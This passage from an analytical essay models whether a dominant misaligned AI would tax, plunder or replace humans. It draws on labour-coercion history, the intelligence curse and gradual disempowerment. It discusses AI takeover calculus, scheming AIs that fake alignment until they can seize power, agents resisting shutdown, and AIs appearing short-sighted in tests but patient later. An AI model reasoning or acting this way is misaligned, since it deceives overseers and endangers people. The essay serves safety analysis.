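- R is what the machines yield in each later period, after their own upkeep. (This R has nothing to do with the risk of revolt in the decision rule.)

An AI that replaces people gets S − K in the first period and R in every later one, which is worth S − K + δR/(1 − δ) today. Taxing is still worth T/(1 − δ), and plundering is worth S + δs/(1 − δ).

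Suppose S = 10, T = 4 and s = 1, as before, and K = 20 and R = 6. If the AI replaces people, it loses 10 in the first period but gains 2 more than the tax in every later period.

| δ | Taxing | Plundering | Replacing | Best option |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 8 | 11 | −4 | Plundering |
| 0.75 | 16 | 13 | 8 | Taxing |
| 0.95 | 80 | 29 | 104 | Replacing |

Taxing overtakes plundering at a δ of about 0.67, which is Thompson's original condition. To find where replacing overtakes taxing, set S − K + δR/(1 − δ) ≥ T/(1 − δ), multiply both sides by 1 − δ and rearrange:

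δ ≥ (T + K − S)/(R + K − S) = 14/16 = 0.875

The AI plunders people if its discount factor, δ, is below 0.67, taxes them if δ is between 0.67 and 0.875, and replaces them if δ is above 0.875. If each period is a year, it taxes people when its other investments return between about 14 and 50 per cent a year.

The payoffs are invented, so the exact limits mean little. How they move is more informative.

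| Cost of replacing people (K) | Yield from machines (R) | Values of δ at which the AI taxes |
|---|---|---|
| 20 | 6 | 0.67 to 0.875 |
| 100 | 6 | 0.67 to 0.98 |
| 10 | 6 | None |
| 20 | 10 | 0.67 to 0.70 |
| 20 | 4 | Everything above 0.67 |

A stronger AI would have a lower K, because it could win more easily, and better machines would raise R. Both changes shrink the range in which people are safe from replacement. In the last row, machines yield no more than the tax, so no amount of patience would make replacing people worthwhile. Patience therefore protects people only if they are the best use of the resources they need, and otherwise makes an AI more willing to accept the losses from removing them.

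Even the last row is less safe than it looks, because it assumes that both streams stay constant. Suppose machines yielded only 3 in the first period after replacing people, less than the tax of 4, but their yield then grew by 5 per cent a period while the tax stayed the same. An AI with a δ above about 0.90 would still replace people. Growth in human output would help only if the tax the AI collected grew about as fast as the machines' yield.

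The extension also assumes that the AI chooses once and for all, whereas a real AI could tax people now and replace them later. If K fell from 20 to 15 as its technology improved, the δ above which the AI would replace people would fall from 0.875 to 0.82. An AI with a δ of 0.85 would then switch to replacement without having become more patient. If it expected this, it might spend part of the tax on making replacement cheaper.

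### What would set an AI's horizon

An AI that expects to lose everything soon will not be patient, even if it has backups and a long life. If it has a chance h of losing everything in each period, it should multiply its discount factor by 1 − h. With the payoffs above, an AI with no other reason to discount the future would tax people if that chance were between 12.5 and 33 per cent a year. It would replace them if the chance were lower and plunder them if it were higher.

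Backups protect an AI against only some of these dangers. In a model by the economists Growiec and Prettner (2025), people can offset the risk of their own death, partly or fully, by having children, but nothing offsets the risk of human extinction, so that risk always makes people more impatient. Much as children do in the model, an AI's copies offset the risk of a fire in a data centre, but not the risk that a company retrains every copy or a rival destroys them all. Growiec and Prettner also find that a greater threat of extinction gives people less incentive to invest in avoiding it. An AI that expected to lose power soon might likewise invest little in anything that would benefit it only later, including the health of the people it taxed.

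Rivals can shorten an AI's time horizon without destroying it. An AI that might lose its territory to a rival would have the same reason to plunder it as the Congolese rebels who could no longer count on next year's taxes.

The source of the danger matters because the AI can end a threat from people by removing them, whereas a threat from a rival AI may remain whatever happens to people. For an AI with a δ of 0.85, taxing is worth 26.7 and replacing is worth 24. If leaving people in place adds a 5 per cent chance each year of losing everything, the value of taxing falls to 20.8, while the value of replacing stays at 24. People who made the AI feel insecure, perhaps hoping to make it impatient, would in this case make coexistence less attractive to it than getting rid of them.

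Newer models are another danger, especially to the earliest AI systems. Redwood Research's *Making deals with early schemers* describes a misaligned AI in March 2028 that wants to control the future but knows it can't overpower even the company that runs it. By December the company has deployed a more capable successor, which eventually takes over. The first AI would gain from this only if the successor happened to share its goals, rewarded it for its help, or had been secretly trained to serve it. Redwood Research thinks none of these is very likely. So an AI that cares about the next billion years can have only a few months to influence them.

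An AI with only a short opportunity like this can still be patient. Redwood Research suggests offering to donate to a foundation that represents the AI's interests if the AI reveals its misalignment or helps with safety work. Most of the money would stay invested until people could check whether the AI had kept its word. The delay would suit an AI that cares about the distant future, but one with a low δ would want its payment now. The proposal is for AI systems with less than about a 1 per cent chance of gaining significant control of the future. An AI with a better chance might decide to attack before its successor arrived.

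### Time preferences in language models

Researchers have begun to measure time preference in today's language models, mostly with questions economists ask people. *EconEvals* (2025) has models choose for a user between $100 now and a different sum after a delay, then finds the yearly interest rate that best fits their choices. For example, a model that starts choosing to wait a year once the later sum reaches $110 would have a rate of roughly 10 per cent. In a further test, the prompt gives the interest rate the user wants applied, which helps to separate a preference for early money from bad arithmetic.

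A single discount rate can describe a model only if its choices are consistent. In *Sparks of Rationality* (2026), models chose between a smaller sum soon and a larger sum of about $25, $55 or $85 later. Someone with stable preferences should wait more often as the reward for waiting grows relative to the delay. Most models did not show this pattern, and whether a model reasons before answering did not fully explain the exceptions. *Temporal Preference Concepts and their Functions in a Large Language Model* (2026) uses a similar forced choice and predicts that a model will pick the sum that is larger after each is multiplied by a weight for its delay. It cautions that the weights that describe people's choices may not describe an AI's.

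Even when a model's answers are consistent, it might be imitating people. In one exchange in *Temporal Preferences in Language Models for Long-Horizon Assistance* (2025), a model had to choose between 20 cents in four weeks and a sum in one week that fell step by step from 20 cents to 13. When asked how it chose, the model replied that it had no use for money and no preference, but had recognised a standard psychology experiment and estimated where a typical impatient person would switch. Models don't always explain their own behaviour accurately, but this explanation is plausible because they learn from a great deal of writing by and about people.

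Researchers can also try to change a model's patience by altering its internal activity. *Intertemporal Preference Steering in Qwen3 via Contrastive Activation Addition* (2026) uses a direction in that activity that separates short-term from long-term answers, and strengthens or weakens it while the model advises a user whether to take one sum now or another later. The experiment combines eight ratios between the sums, twelve delays and eight scales, from small sums to large, for 768 answers at each setting. The study presents the result as evidence that the direction affects advice about money, although the researchers had not used such questions to find it.

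We can learn very little from these experiments about whether a future AI would tax people or replace them. The money belongs to a user, so the model gives up nothing by waiting, and its advice about a few dollars need not reflect how far into the future its own goals extend. A model could recommend taking $100 today and still, when working on a long project, give up a lot now for a result next year. The steering experiment matters more because it suggests that developers might one day be able to choose how patient their AI systems are.

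### Would a short-sighted AI be safer?

Thompson warns developers against making AI short-sighted, though others, including the philosophers Joe Carlsmith and Elliott Thornley, have suggested that doing so would help. Carlsmith argues that training AI systems to pursue long-term goals makes them more likely to acquire goals that reach beyond their training. Such goals can motivate an AI to pretend to be aligned until it has a chance to gain power, a motive that an AI concerned only with the next hour would lack if that chance were a year away.

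Much the same applies to shutdown. *Revisiting the shutdown problem* (2026) sets out Thornley's result that, under six assumptions about how agents choose, those that think they can achieve more by staying on will try to prevent anyone from switching them off. An AI with little interest in the future would expect to achieve little by staying on. Thornley's own proposal is to train agents to have no preference about how long they run, which is a bit different from making them short-sighted. Such an agent could still plan patiently for the time it had, so Thompson's warning may not apply to it.

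Ryan Greenblatt counts impatience among the reasons an AI that had taken over might let its industry kill people. He also expects a short-sighted AI to be less likely to attempt a takeover and more willing to accept a deal. This is consistent with Thompson's warning, because Thompson assumes that the AI is already dominant. Whether impatience raises or lowers the total risk depends on the sizes of these effects. Suppose a patient AI had a 20 per cent chance of taking over and would then have a 25 per cent chance of killing everyone, for a total risk of 5 per cent. If a short-sighted AI had a 5 per cent chance of taking over, its total risk would be no higher, even if it were certain to kill everyone afterwards.

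Thompson's warning is weaker still if an AI can replace people with machines. In the extended model, the least patient AI repeatedly robs people but leaves them alive to produce a little more, while the most patient one removes them. A short-sighted AI would be a terrible ruler, but it would not spend years building machines to replace people.

The forum post *two stupid ai alignment ideas* describes an extremely short-sighted AI that discounts the future by 35 per cent an hour. The AI can steal enough material for 10 paperclips now, or behave well and turn the Earth into 6 × 10²⁷ paperclips next week. Over the 168 hours in a week, the discount factor shrinks to 0.65¹⁶⁸, or about 4 × 10⁻³², so next week's paperclips are worth about 0.0002 of a paperclip today. The AI therefore steals now, which reveals that it is misaligned.

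Readers of the post found serious problems with this. An AI that cares about nothing beyond today would accept a plan that made a few extra paperclips now and destroyed the universe tomorrow. If it wrote code for other AI systems, it would not care whether they were short-sighted too, as long as they did what it wanted in their first five minutes. It would also be much less useful, because companies will want AI systems to make scientific discoveries and run businesses. Forethought's *Risk-Averse AIs* (2026), which Thornley co-wrote, says this seems to require caring about what happens beyond the immediate future.

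Forethought would rather make AI systems cautious than impatient. It recommends training them so that each extra dollar is worth less to them than the last, for example by giving a wealth of w dollars a utility of 1 − e^(−0.01w). Suppose such an AI has a 50 per cent chance of taking over the universe if it rebels, and a 51 per cent chance of getting paid if it cooperates. No amount of wealth can bring its utility above 1, so rebelling is worth at most 0.5. A 51 per cent chance of about $394 is worth slightly more. At a discount rate of 10 per cent a year, that payment is equivalent to a wage of about 10 cents a day. A more patient AI, with a lower discount rate, would accept an even lower wage.

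One objection is that the AI's developers are a constant danger to it. If there were a 1 per cent chance each month that they would wipe out its savings, the total risk over five years would be 45 per cent, and a patient AI might prefer to escape now at a one-off risk of 20 per cent. Thornley replies that a sufficiently cautious AI would "behave effectively myopically", even though it isn't indifferent to the future. At any moment it cares about getting roughly its next $400 and hardly at all about anything more. At $10 a day it would have that in 40 days, during which the risk from its developers would be only about 1.3 per cent.

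Caution no longer keeps an AI from rebelling once it is almost sure of winning. An AI with this utility function and a salary worth $800 today would rebel only if its chance of success were above 99.97 per cent, but a superintelligence might have such a chance. One critic in the discussion thread *risk averse ais* suggests that cautious AI systems might do nothing, or accept deals, until AI systems take over. Thornley accepts that paying AIs would eventually stop working, but thinks people could buy a lot of useful safety work before then.

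Short-sightedness might not last long. An AI with the kind of impatience common in people may have a reason to remove it. *two stupid ai alignment ideas* describes an agent that values a paperclip now at 1, a paperclip in the next period at 0.1 and one in the period after that at 0.09. It would rather have five paperclips in two periods, worth 0.45, than one in the next, worth 0.1. But once the next period arrives, the single paperclip will be worth 1 and the five only 0.5, so the agent will change its mind. If it could edit itself, it would do so now to prevent this. An agent with a constant discount factor δ would have no such reason, since it never changes its mind in this way.

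Copies could also bring back long-term planning. *Open Problems with Myopia* considers a series of identical short-sighted agents, each with a button that, for example, takes 1 point from it and gives its successor 10. An agent that cares only about itself gains nothing directly by pressing, but it may still press if it is confident that its predecessor reasoned exactly as it does. It would then conclude that the agents who press are the ones who receive the 10 points, for a net gain of 9. Redwood Research's *Risk from fitness-seeking AIs* describes a more ordinary route, in which AI systems that start out selfish and unambitious could develop coordinated, long-term goals during use, for example because many copies share the same context. An AI could then be short-sighted when its developers tested it and patient by the time it was strong enough to replace them.

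## Using people without preserving a flourishing civilisation

A patient AI that found people worth keeping would still have to choose how to keep them. The taxed population in Thompson's model has homes, families and its own economy. An AI following the decision rwould leave people these things only if it could not get the same benefits with fewer resources. It might have several ways to get those benefits with fewer resources, and most of them would end civilisation in its current form.

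### Ways of using people

| Use | What the AI would get | People needed | Freedom left to them |
|---|---|---|---|
| Forced labour | Goods and services of many kinds | Up to billions | Little, though they might keep their families and customs |
| A small captive workforce | The few jobs that machines do badly | Thousands to millions | Almost none |
| Temporary use | Repairs, mining and building until robots take over | Many millions at first, then none | Possibly a good deal until then |
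| Recordings and brain scans | Knowledge of human bodies, minds and skills | None once the recording is complete | None |
| A preserved sample | Something to study, or a reserve in case people prove useful | Hundreds to thousands | Anything from a cage to a nature reserve |

Forced labour would probably preserve the most people, since a workforce that has to last for generations needs families, food and some medical care. But if machines were bad at only a few jobs, such as repairing old power stations, the AI could keep the people who did those jobs captive, train a few successors and let everyone else die.

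People might find it hard to recognise that an AI was using them only temporarily. An AI that still needed human labour might leave civilisation running, and even make people richer, until robots could do the work. People could therefore infer very little about the next ten years from ten good years under such an AI.

Recordings would be enough for an AI that only wanted information about people. If it could run brain scans as working minds, which nobody can yet do, it could make a million copies of one good engineer. The copies would need electricity but no farmland, and the AI could restart each of them every morning, rested and with no memory of the day before.

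An AI that wanted to know how human societies develop might leave a preserved sample of people freer than the captive workforce, because interfering would spoil the experiment. But it would have the same reason not to intervene in their wars and epidemics.

### How many people an owner would keep

Suppose that N people together produce 100,000 × √N units a year, and that each person's upkeep is one unit. The square root is a simple way to represent diminishing returns, because four times as many people produce only twice as much. Differentiating shows that one more person adds 50,000/√N units.

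| People | Output (billions) | Upkeep (billions) | Surplus (billions) | Output added by one more person |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 million | 1.0 | 0.1 | 0.9 | 5.0 |
| 1 billion | 3.2 | 1.0 | 2.2 | 1.6 |
| 2.5 billion | 5.0 | 2.5 | 2.5 | 1.0 |
| 5 billion | 7.1 | 5.0 | 2.1 | 0.7 |
| 8 billion | 8.9 | 8.0 | 0.9 | 0.6 |

All eight billion people together produce more than they use up, so an AI that had to keep everyone or no one would keep everyone, unless it had a better use for the resources. But an AI that could choose how many people to keep would stop at 2.5 billion, where the last person's output equals that person's upkeep. It would gain about 1.6 billion units a year more than if it kept all eight billion.

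The number of people it would most benefit the AI to keep falls quickly as machines improve. If the resources that support one person would earn the AI 20 units elsewhere, keeping that person means giving up 20 units, and the AI would keep only 6.25 million people. If better machines also cut the value of everything people produce to a tenth of what it was, the AI would keep 62,500.

These figures depend on diminishing returns. If people mainly produced ideas, and each new researcher had as many useful ones as the last, the AI would have no reason to stop at 2.5 billion. But researchers often duplicate each other's work, and most people aren't researchers. An AI that chose how many people to keep would presumably also choose which ones, and might have no use for anyone too old or too ill to work.

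### Why owners use force

The AI would also have to decide whether to pay its workers or force them to work. Evsey Domar's *The Causes of Slavery* (1969) asks why Russian peasants, who were free before 1550, had become serfs a hundred years later. The government needed a large army and supported many of its soldiers by giving them land. The land earned them little, because it was plentiful and there were too few people to farm it. Peasants could move to another landlord or to newly conquered land along the Volga, so landlords who wanted workers had to let them keep nearly everything they produced. The government gradually took away the peasants' right to move, and landlords could then take whatever the peasants produced above subsistence. Domar concludes that free land, free peasants and landowners who do not work can't all exist together, although any two can.

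Domar also works out when a profit-seeking owner would free a slave. Suppose a slave produces 8 units and needs 3 to live on, while a free worker would produce 10 but demand a wage of 7. The owner keeps 5 units from the slave and would keep only 3 from the free worker. Freeing the slave would raise total output by 2, but the owner would not do it because he would lose 2.

The free worker can demand 7 only because other employers would pay that much. An AI with no rivals might be able to offer 4, keep 6, and let people go wherever they liked, since they would still have to work for it. The AI would then do better with free workers than with slaves, but the workers' freedom would be worth very little to them.

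Domar expects slavery to end in a society without technical progress. As the population grows, each extra worker adds less, until a worker produces barely enough to live on. Owning people is then pointless, and they "become free provided they stay poor". Machines could lower the value of human work in much the same way. But a landlord still has a reason to keep poor, free people as tenants, because he needs somebody to farm the land, while an AI with enough machines would have no such reason.

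The Black Death is a problem for Domar's theory. It made labour much scarcer in Western Europe after 1348, yet serfdom declined there. VoxEU's *Labour scarcity and labour coercion* gives one explanation from Domar's critics, which is that abundant empty land gave peasants better alternatives to serving a lord.

*The Economics of Labor Coercion* (Acemoglu and Wolitzky, 2011) combines both effects in one model. An employer can see whether a job succeeds but not how hard the worker tries. The employer can reward success, punish failure and spend money on "guns", the paper's term for guards, confiscated identity papers, friendly courts and anything else that makes refusing the job worse for the worker. Using g units of coercion reduces the value of refusing, to the worker, from ū to ū − g.

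Each unit of coercion lets the employer cut the reward for success by one unit. This saves 0.9 units on average if the worker succeeds nine times in ten, but only 0.3 if the worker succeeds three times in ten. Employers therefore gain most from coercing the people who work hardest. They also coerce more when the work is more valuable, so a worker is worse off with a more productive employer. In an ordinary labour market, workers tend to be better off with a more productive employer. This result is worrying because a superintelligence might be the most productive employer in history.

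In the model, better alternatives protect workers because a worker who could do well elsewhere is harder to motivate and less worth coercing. Scarce labour raises the price of what workers produce, which encourages coercion, but it can also improve their alternatives, which discourages it. Acemoglu and Wolitzky suggest that the effect on prices was probably stronger in Eastern Europe, where serfdom spread as the population fell.

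What matters for the value of running away is whether a runaway can get clear of coercive employers altogether. If the chance of ending up with another one is γ (gamma), the average level of coercion is G, and a free job is worth ũ, then

ū = ũ − γG/(1 − γ)

With ũ = 10 and G = 2, running away is worth 8 if γ is 0.5 and −8 if γ is 0.9. Under an AI that controlled everything, γ would be close to 1 and people would have to accept almost any terms. The usual objection to Domar's conclusion, that scarce workers can go somewhere better, would therefore not apply.

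### Work that force does badly

Even owners with complete power over their slaves have sometimes preferred to reward them. *Slavery and Supervision in Comparative Perspective* (Fenoaltea, 1984) explains this by distinguishing work that mainly takes effort from work that mainly takes care. Pain and close supervision can make somebody carry more ore, but they are much less useful for making somebody tend a vine well. This is partly because anger and fear help with physical but not mental work, and partly because a resentful worker can do a lot of damage.

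Slaves could do much more damage with some crops than with others. Fenoaltea estimates that on American plantations before the Civil War, the property a careless or malicious slave could easily harm was worth about a quarter of the price of an average slave. A slave in a Roman vineyard tended vines that had cost about five times the slave's own price to establish. At the silver mines of Potosí, in what is now Bolivia, skilled free men cut the ore from the rock, and unfree workers carried and ground it. Many slaves who mined gold in the Colombian Chocó gained their freedom, which fits the pattern because they got the gold out of loose river deposits, and this took more care than strength.

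In an extension of Acemoglu and Wolitzky's model, coercion also discourages workers from learning skills that would make them more productive for their present employer, because the employer would respond with more coercion. They put too much effort into skills that would help them elsewhere. An AI that wanted skilled engineers might therefore do better by letting them benefit from what they learned.

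Close surveillance would remove some of these limits. If an employer could observe effort perfectly, it could dictate how hard everyone worked, and in Acemoglu and Wolitzky's model the amount of coercion would no longer depend on workers' alternatives. The employer would also never have to carry out a punishment, because workers would know that it would catch any disobedience. That would be an improvement, but workers would still live under the threat of violence and would end up no better off than if they had refused to work.

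Surveillance is less useful when nobody knows in advance what good work looks like. An AI could see that a mathematician had spent all day at a desk, but not which ideas the mathematician would have had in a better mood. It could instead reward results with comfort, company and interesting problems, none of which requires freedom. The Soviet aircraft designer Andrei Tupolev developed the Tu-2 bomber while imprisoned in a design bureau run by the secret police.

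I can think of one kind of work that would need a bit more freedom than that, which is looking for blind spots in the AI's thinking. The AI would have to let people disagree with it, since frightened people would tell it what they thought it wanted to hear. But they would not need to be able to leave, choose their own rulers or have children.

### Potosí

The Spanish Empire came close to calculating how many people it needed. From 1573 to 1812, its *mita* system required more than 200 indigenous communities to send a seventh of their adult men to the silver mines at Potosí or the mercury mines at Huancavelica, in Peru. Potosí is more than 4,000 metres above sea level, and some men travelled 1,000 kilometres to get there.

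In *The Persistent Effects of Peru's Mining Mita* (2010), the economist Melissa Dell describes how free workers produced plenty of silver in the 1550s, but epidemics then killed much of the population and wages rose. The viceroy, Francisco Toledo, ordered an inventory of the mines to find the smallest number of conscripts that would restore the old output. The *mita* assigned 14,181 men to Potosí and 3,280 to Huancavelica. An existing rule limited labour drafts to a seventh of a community's men at a time. One drawback of forced labour was the risk of wiping out the population, as earlier Spanish mining ventures had done in the Caribbean. Domar and Thompson would expect a ruler to behave roughly this way, using force because labour was scarce and limiting the draft so that the workforce would last.

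Dell measures the long-run effects by comparing places just inside and just outside the boundary of the *mita* region. Along the stretch of boundary in the study, the two sides had similar altitudes, populations and taxes before the *mita* began, so later differences are probably due to the *mita*. Almost two centuries after it ended, households on the inside consumed about 25 per cent less, and stunted growth was about 6 percentage points more common among their children. The consumption figure is uncertain because, of the three ways Dell controls for location, the most flexible gives a gap of about the same size that is not statistically significant. Many people also fled the *mita*, and if the most capable were more likely to leave, their departure may explain part of the gap.

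The comparison also supports Thompson on one point. The colonial government restricted large estates inside the *mita* region because they would have competed with the *mita* for workers. Outside the region, estate owners had secure rights to their land for centuries, and they used their political connections to get roads built that small farmers still use. Dell thinks these owners shielded ordinary people from an even more exploitative state, though they did not aim to make them prosperous. Olson would probably have expected owners with a lasting stake in a place to behave this way.

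### The Congo Free State

King Leopold II of Belgium set no such limits. He ruled the Congo Free State as his personal colony from 1885 to 1908 and struggled to cover its costs until the pneumatic tyre created a huge demand for rubber. In 1892 he gave two companies, Abir and Anversoise, the sole right to collect rubber in large areas of the north.

According to the economists Sara Lowes and Eduardo Montero in *Concessions, Violence, and Indirect Rule* (2021), the companies tied their European agents' pay to the amount of rubber collected. They had their own militias and the support of the colony's army. They made village chiefs enforce the rubber quotas, and killed and replaced those who refused. They invested almost nothing, because collecting rubber took little equipment or training and they could use the rivers for transport.

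Historians estimate that about 10 million people, roughly half the population of the Congo, died between 1880 and 1920. The figure is very uncertain because there was no reliable census. It also covers the whole country and some years outside Leopold's rule, and disease and hunger killed many of the victims. Even so, the deaths do not suggest that Leopold was looking after a valuable workforce. Lowes and Montero use the same kind of boundary comparison as Dell and find that people from the former concessions still have less education, less wealth and worse health than their neighbours.

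On paper, the companies had a long horizon. Abir's contract gave it rights for 30 years, although the concession lasted only 14. But the agents were paid for immediate rubber output and had no stake in the later years. The rubber was also running out. In an earlier version of their paper, *Blood Rubber* (2016), Lowes and Montero note that people struggled to meet their quotas as wild rubber became scarcer. As less rubber remained to collect, even a healthy collector became less valuable to the company.

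An AI might avoid the first problem by using copies of itself as overseers, since they could share its goals and patience. The second problem would be worse, because if robots were about to replace people, human workers everywhere would be losing their future value at once.

### Cruelty that pays

Thompson relies on an AI's self-interest to protect its slaves, but self-interest would not prevent cruelty that benefits the AI. Threats are one example, because in Acemoglu and Wolitzky's model they make people work harder for less pay.

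Overwork is another example. Suppose a worker yields 10 units a year after upkeep at a pace that can last for decades, and 16 units a year at a pace that kills after four years. If robots will take over in six years, the slower pace yields 60 units in total and the faster pace yields 64, so the AI does better by working the person to death. It would choose the slower pace only if it expected to need the work for at least seven years. This is true even of a perfectly patient AI, because these figures do not discount the future. The worker's safety depends on how long the AI will need people, and building robots would shorten that time.

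An AI with more people than it needed might never have a reason to choose the slower pace. It could replace each worker who died, and would gain by doing so as long as finding and training a replacement took less than 24 units, or about two and a half years of output at the slower pace. Surgeons would be much safer than porters, because they are harder to replace. When workers are scarce, their owner has more reason to keep them alive but also more reason to stop them leaving.

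An AI might have kinder methods than human masters had. If contented workers produced more and needed fewer guards, it could keep them entertained, treat their pain, or perhaps alter their brains so that they enjoyed the work. They would suffer less than plantation slaves did, and this may be the best outcome that Thompson's reasoning can support when people have no bargaining power. Few people would choose it, though, and showing that humans would survive does not show that their lives would be worth living. The Spanish state had good reasons to keep the *mita* communities going, and did so for nearly 240 years, but many of their members gave up their land and families to escape.

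## Would the people who own AI still need everyone else?

Spanish officials forced people to work at Potosí because they wanted silver and had no other way to dig it up. People who owned AI systems that could do any job would not need human workers. Even if these systems were not misaligned and did whatever their owners asked, the owners themselves could apply the decision rule to everyone else. They would decide how much to spend on wages, schools and hospitals, and rarely whether anybody should die, but people with no other income could die if that spending were low enough.

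### The intelligence curse

Drago and Laine (2025) argue in *The Intelligence Curse* that governments and companies look after ordinary people because people bring in money, through taxes or profits, and can remove those in charge, through elections or revolt. The first reason is close to Olson's encompassing interest. AI that could do everyone's work would take away the first reason and might weaken the second.

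Suppose a government takes 30 per cent of all income and spends $15,000 on a year of training that raises a worker's pay by $4,000 a year for the next 40 years. The government collects an extra $1,200 a year, which has a present value of about $27,700 at 3 per cent interest, so the training pays for itself. If competition from AI cut the rise in pay to $1,000 a year, the extra tax would be worth only about $6,900, and the government would lose money on the training. It would then have no financial reason to train anybody, even if taxes on AI companies had made it richer than ever.

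Companies would face a similar change. Silicon Valley firms have offered programmers free meals and laundry because unhappy programmers could leave for a competitor. Drago and Laine imagine an AI system that does a junior employee's job for $10,000 a year, at least 80 per cent less than the employee costs. They expect most large firms to stop hiring juniors before they fire anyone. As the systems improved, firms would lay off increasingly senior staff until only the top executives were left. A firm that kept its staff out of loyalty would lose business to competitors that had replaced theirs with AI.

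Talented people would lose influence too. Even a rich investor now has to find gifted people, who are rare, hard to recognise and often committed to their own projects. But anyone with enough chips could copy a gifted AI. Money would therefore buy results more easily, and people who started without it would have little chance of earning much through ability. Drago and Laine think that those who were rich when AI took over most work could keep their advantage more or less permanently.

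### Disempowerment without a villain

The owners Drago and Laine describe may be selfish, but they know what they want and get it. In *Gradual Disempowerment*, Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues (2025) describe a loss of human influence that requires no selfish owner and no AI that seeks power. They argue that economies, governments and cultures serve people reasonably well partly because people steer them on purpose, for example by voting and choosing what to buy, and partly because they could not run without human workers, taxpayers, officials and audiences. This dependence is easy to overlook because every society so far has had it.

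The process could start with ordinary decisions. A company lets AI choose its suppliers because competitors that do so decide faster. A government automates its offices and its army because a rival has. AI companies use their growing profits to lobby against rules that would slow them down. Every AI system might do exactly what its user asked, while people as a whole had less and less say over what happened.

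The owners could lose control too. Kulveit and colleagues doubt that people could closely oversee AI systems that work so fast and on such a large scale. If companies run by humans were failing, an owner might hand a company over to AI. The owner would still collect the dividends, but might understand little of what the company did. It would then matter less whether such owners needed other people, because the owners would no longer be making the decisions.

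In the milder version, people become richer but control a shrinking share of the economy. In the harsher one, they struggle to meet basic needs in a world that looks wealthy, because AI companies outbid them for land and energy or because the supply chains they rely on decay once serving people is no longer profitable. This resembles what Barnett and Restrepo expect when land and energy are scarce, except that nobody has to seize anything.

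*Why do we need social singularity?* (2026), a critique of such scenarios, points out that they assume, explicitly or implicitly, uninterrupted progress in AI. If progress stalled while some essential work still needed people, those people would keep some bargaining power. Competition is also easier to resist than the scenario implies. Governments have banned child labour and leaded petrol, although both saved companies money. But those governments answered to people they needed, and Kulveit and colleagues expect that to change. Their argument is strongest for competition between countries, because no government can impose a ban on all the others.

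### What oil money does to governments

No economy runs on AI yet, but some governments already get much of their income without much work from their citizens. Political scientists call these rentier states. Oil supplies about 75 per cent of Saudi Arabia's government revenue, according to Drago and Laine, who expect AI to make other governments less dependent on their citizens' work too. They cite evidence that countries rich in natural resources tend to have slower growth and more poverty, a pattern known as the "resource curse".

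Economists disagree about whether the resource curse exists. The best-known early study, Sachs and Warner's *Natural Resource Abundance and Economic Growth* (1995), found that countries with large resource exports relative to their economies around 1970 grew more slowly over the next two decades. Critics replied that this ratio is misleading, because exports of oil or copper look large next to an economy that is small for other reasons, such as war or bad government. *Natural Resources and Economic Growth* (Havranek, Horvath and Zeynalov, 2016) reviewed 605 estimates from 43 studies. About 40 per cent of the studies found that resources harmed growth, another 40 per cent found no effect and the rest found a benefit. The review found weak overall support for the curse after allowing for unpublished results and differences in method.

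The evidence is also mixed on the intelligence curse's main concern, which is whether rulers who don't need their people's taxes stop answering to them. In *Do Natural Resources Fuel Authoritarianism?*, Haber and Menaldo (2011) followed individual countries over time, using data going back to the nineteenth century, instead of comparing oil states with others. They found no sign that countries became more authoritarian as they came to rely more on resources. Andersen and Ross (2014) replied in *The Big Oil Change* that looking at such a long period obscures a change: oil became an obstacle to democracy only after the 1970s, when governments took control of the industry from foreign companies and began to keep most of the money. If they are right, oil's effect depends on who receives the income, which fits Drago and Laine's argument fairly well.

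Masi and Ricciuti (2019), whom Drago and Laine cite, studied what happened to countries after they discovered oil. Most became less democratic, but those that were already quite democratic did not.

Norway is the standard example of good institutions sharing out a windfall. It had been a stable democracy since 1905, with honest officials and working courts, before anyone found oil there. Its oil fund now holds more than $1.7 trillion, or over $300,000 for each Norwegian. But only about 30 per cent of government revenue comes from oil, so the government still has a strong financial interest in healthy, educated workers. Norway's record is encouraging, but it can't show how good institutions would hold up if the government hardly needed its citizens' work.

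Dictatorships also differ in how generously they treat their people. The political scientists Ferdinand Eibl and Steffen Hertog compare Oman with Equatorial Guinea. Each had resource income of slightly more than $8,000 per person a year between 1995 and 2014, and each was ruled by a single autocrat for decades. Oman's child mortality fell from 159 per 1,000 births in 1971 to 9 in 2010. Equatorial Guinea, where the president's circle kept the money, reduced infant mortality only from 263 to 109. Eibl and Hertog explain generosity like Oman's by the threat of revolt. Sultan Qaboos came to power in 1970 during a rebellion in the south, so he had good reason to win people over.

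The comparison suggests that rulers with oil money can treat people well without needing their taxes, as long as the rulers have reason to fear them. Drago and Laine doubt that this would protect anyone from a ruler with advanced AI, who could watch for revolts and use drones to stop them. Unlike oil, AI doesn't run out, so rulers would also have less reason to develop other industries that employ people. And even the worst oil states need human soldiers, engineers and officials, and have to keep them loyal.

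Drago and Laine's example of the Democratic Republic of the Congo is less convincing. They contrast the country's $24 trillion worth of minerals with the poverty of most Congolese. But most of those minerals are still in the ground, where they earn the government nothing, and decades of war could explain the poverty even without a resource curse.

### American workers' share of income

If owners were starting to need workers less, workers' share of income should fall, and in the United States it has. Employees' pay and benefits made up 49.6 per cent of gross domestic income, the total earned from producing goods and services, in the third quarter of 2026, according to Commerce Department figures. Main Street Independent's *Workers' share of US income falls to 49.6% in third quarter* (2026) reports that 2026 is on track to be the only year since 1929 in which workers have received less than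 half. Their share fell while the economy was growing quickly. Total income rose at an annual rate of 4.4 per cent after inflation, and corporate profits rose by $206 billion in the quarter, according to the Bureau of Economic Analysis' *GDP (Second Estimate) and Corporate Profits, 3rd Quarter 2026* (2026).

Most of this decline is too old to blame on AI. *A new low for American workers* (Crosby, 2026) reports that a separate measure, which covers businesses outside farming and includes an estimate for the self-employed, fell from 63.9 per cent in early 2000 to 52.8 per cent in the second quarter of 2026, the lowest since records began in 1947. But *U.S. workers' share of national income falls to a new low* (Phillips, 2026) puts it mostly between 54 and 57 per cent since 2010. Most of the fall since 2000 therefore came before 2010, long before companies had AI that could write a report or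 a computer program. Economists have blamed imports, weaker unions and the growing power of large companies, among other things.

AI may have contributed to the latest part of the fall, but we can't tell how much from the 49.6 per cent figure, which doesn't separate AI income from other income. Gross domestic income also includes an allowance for equipment wearing out, so a boom in data centres full of short-lived chips could lower the workers' share even if profits stayed the same.

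A smaller share does not have to mean lower pay, either. If the economy doubled in size while the workers' share fell from 50 to 30 per cent, workers as a group would earn 20 per cent more than before. They might still lose influence, which depends partly on how much of the economy would stop if they stopped working. For now, workers' share is nearly half, so American companies and tax collectors depend heavily on human work.

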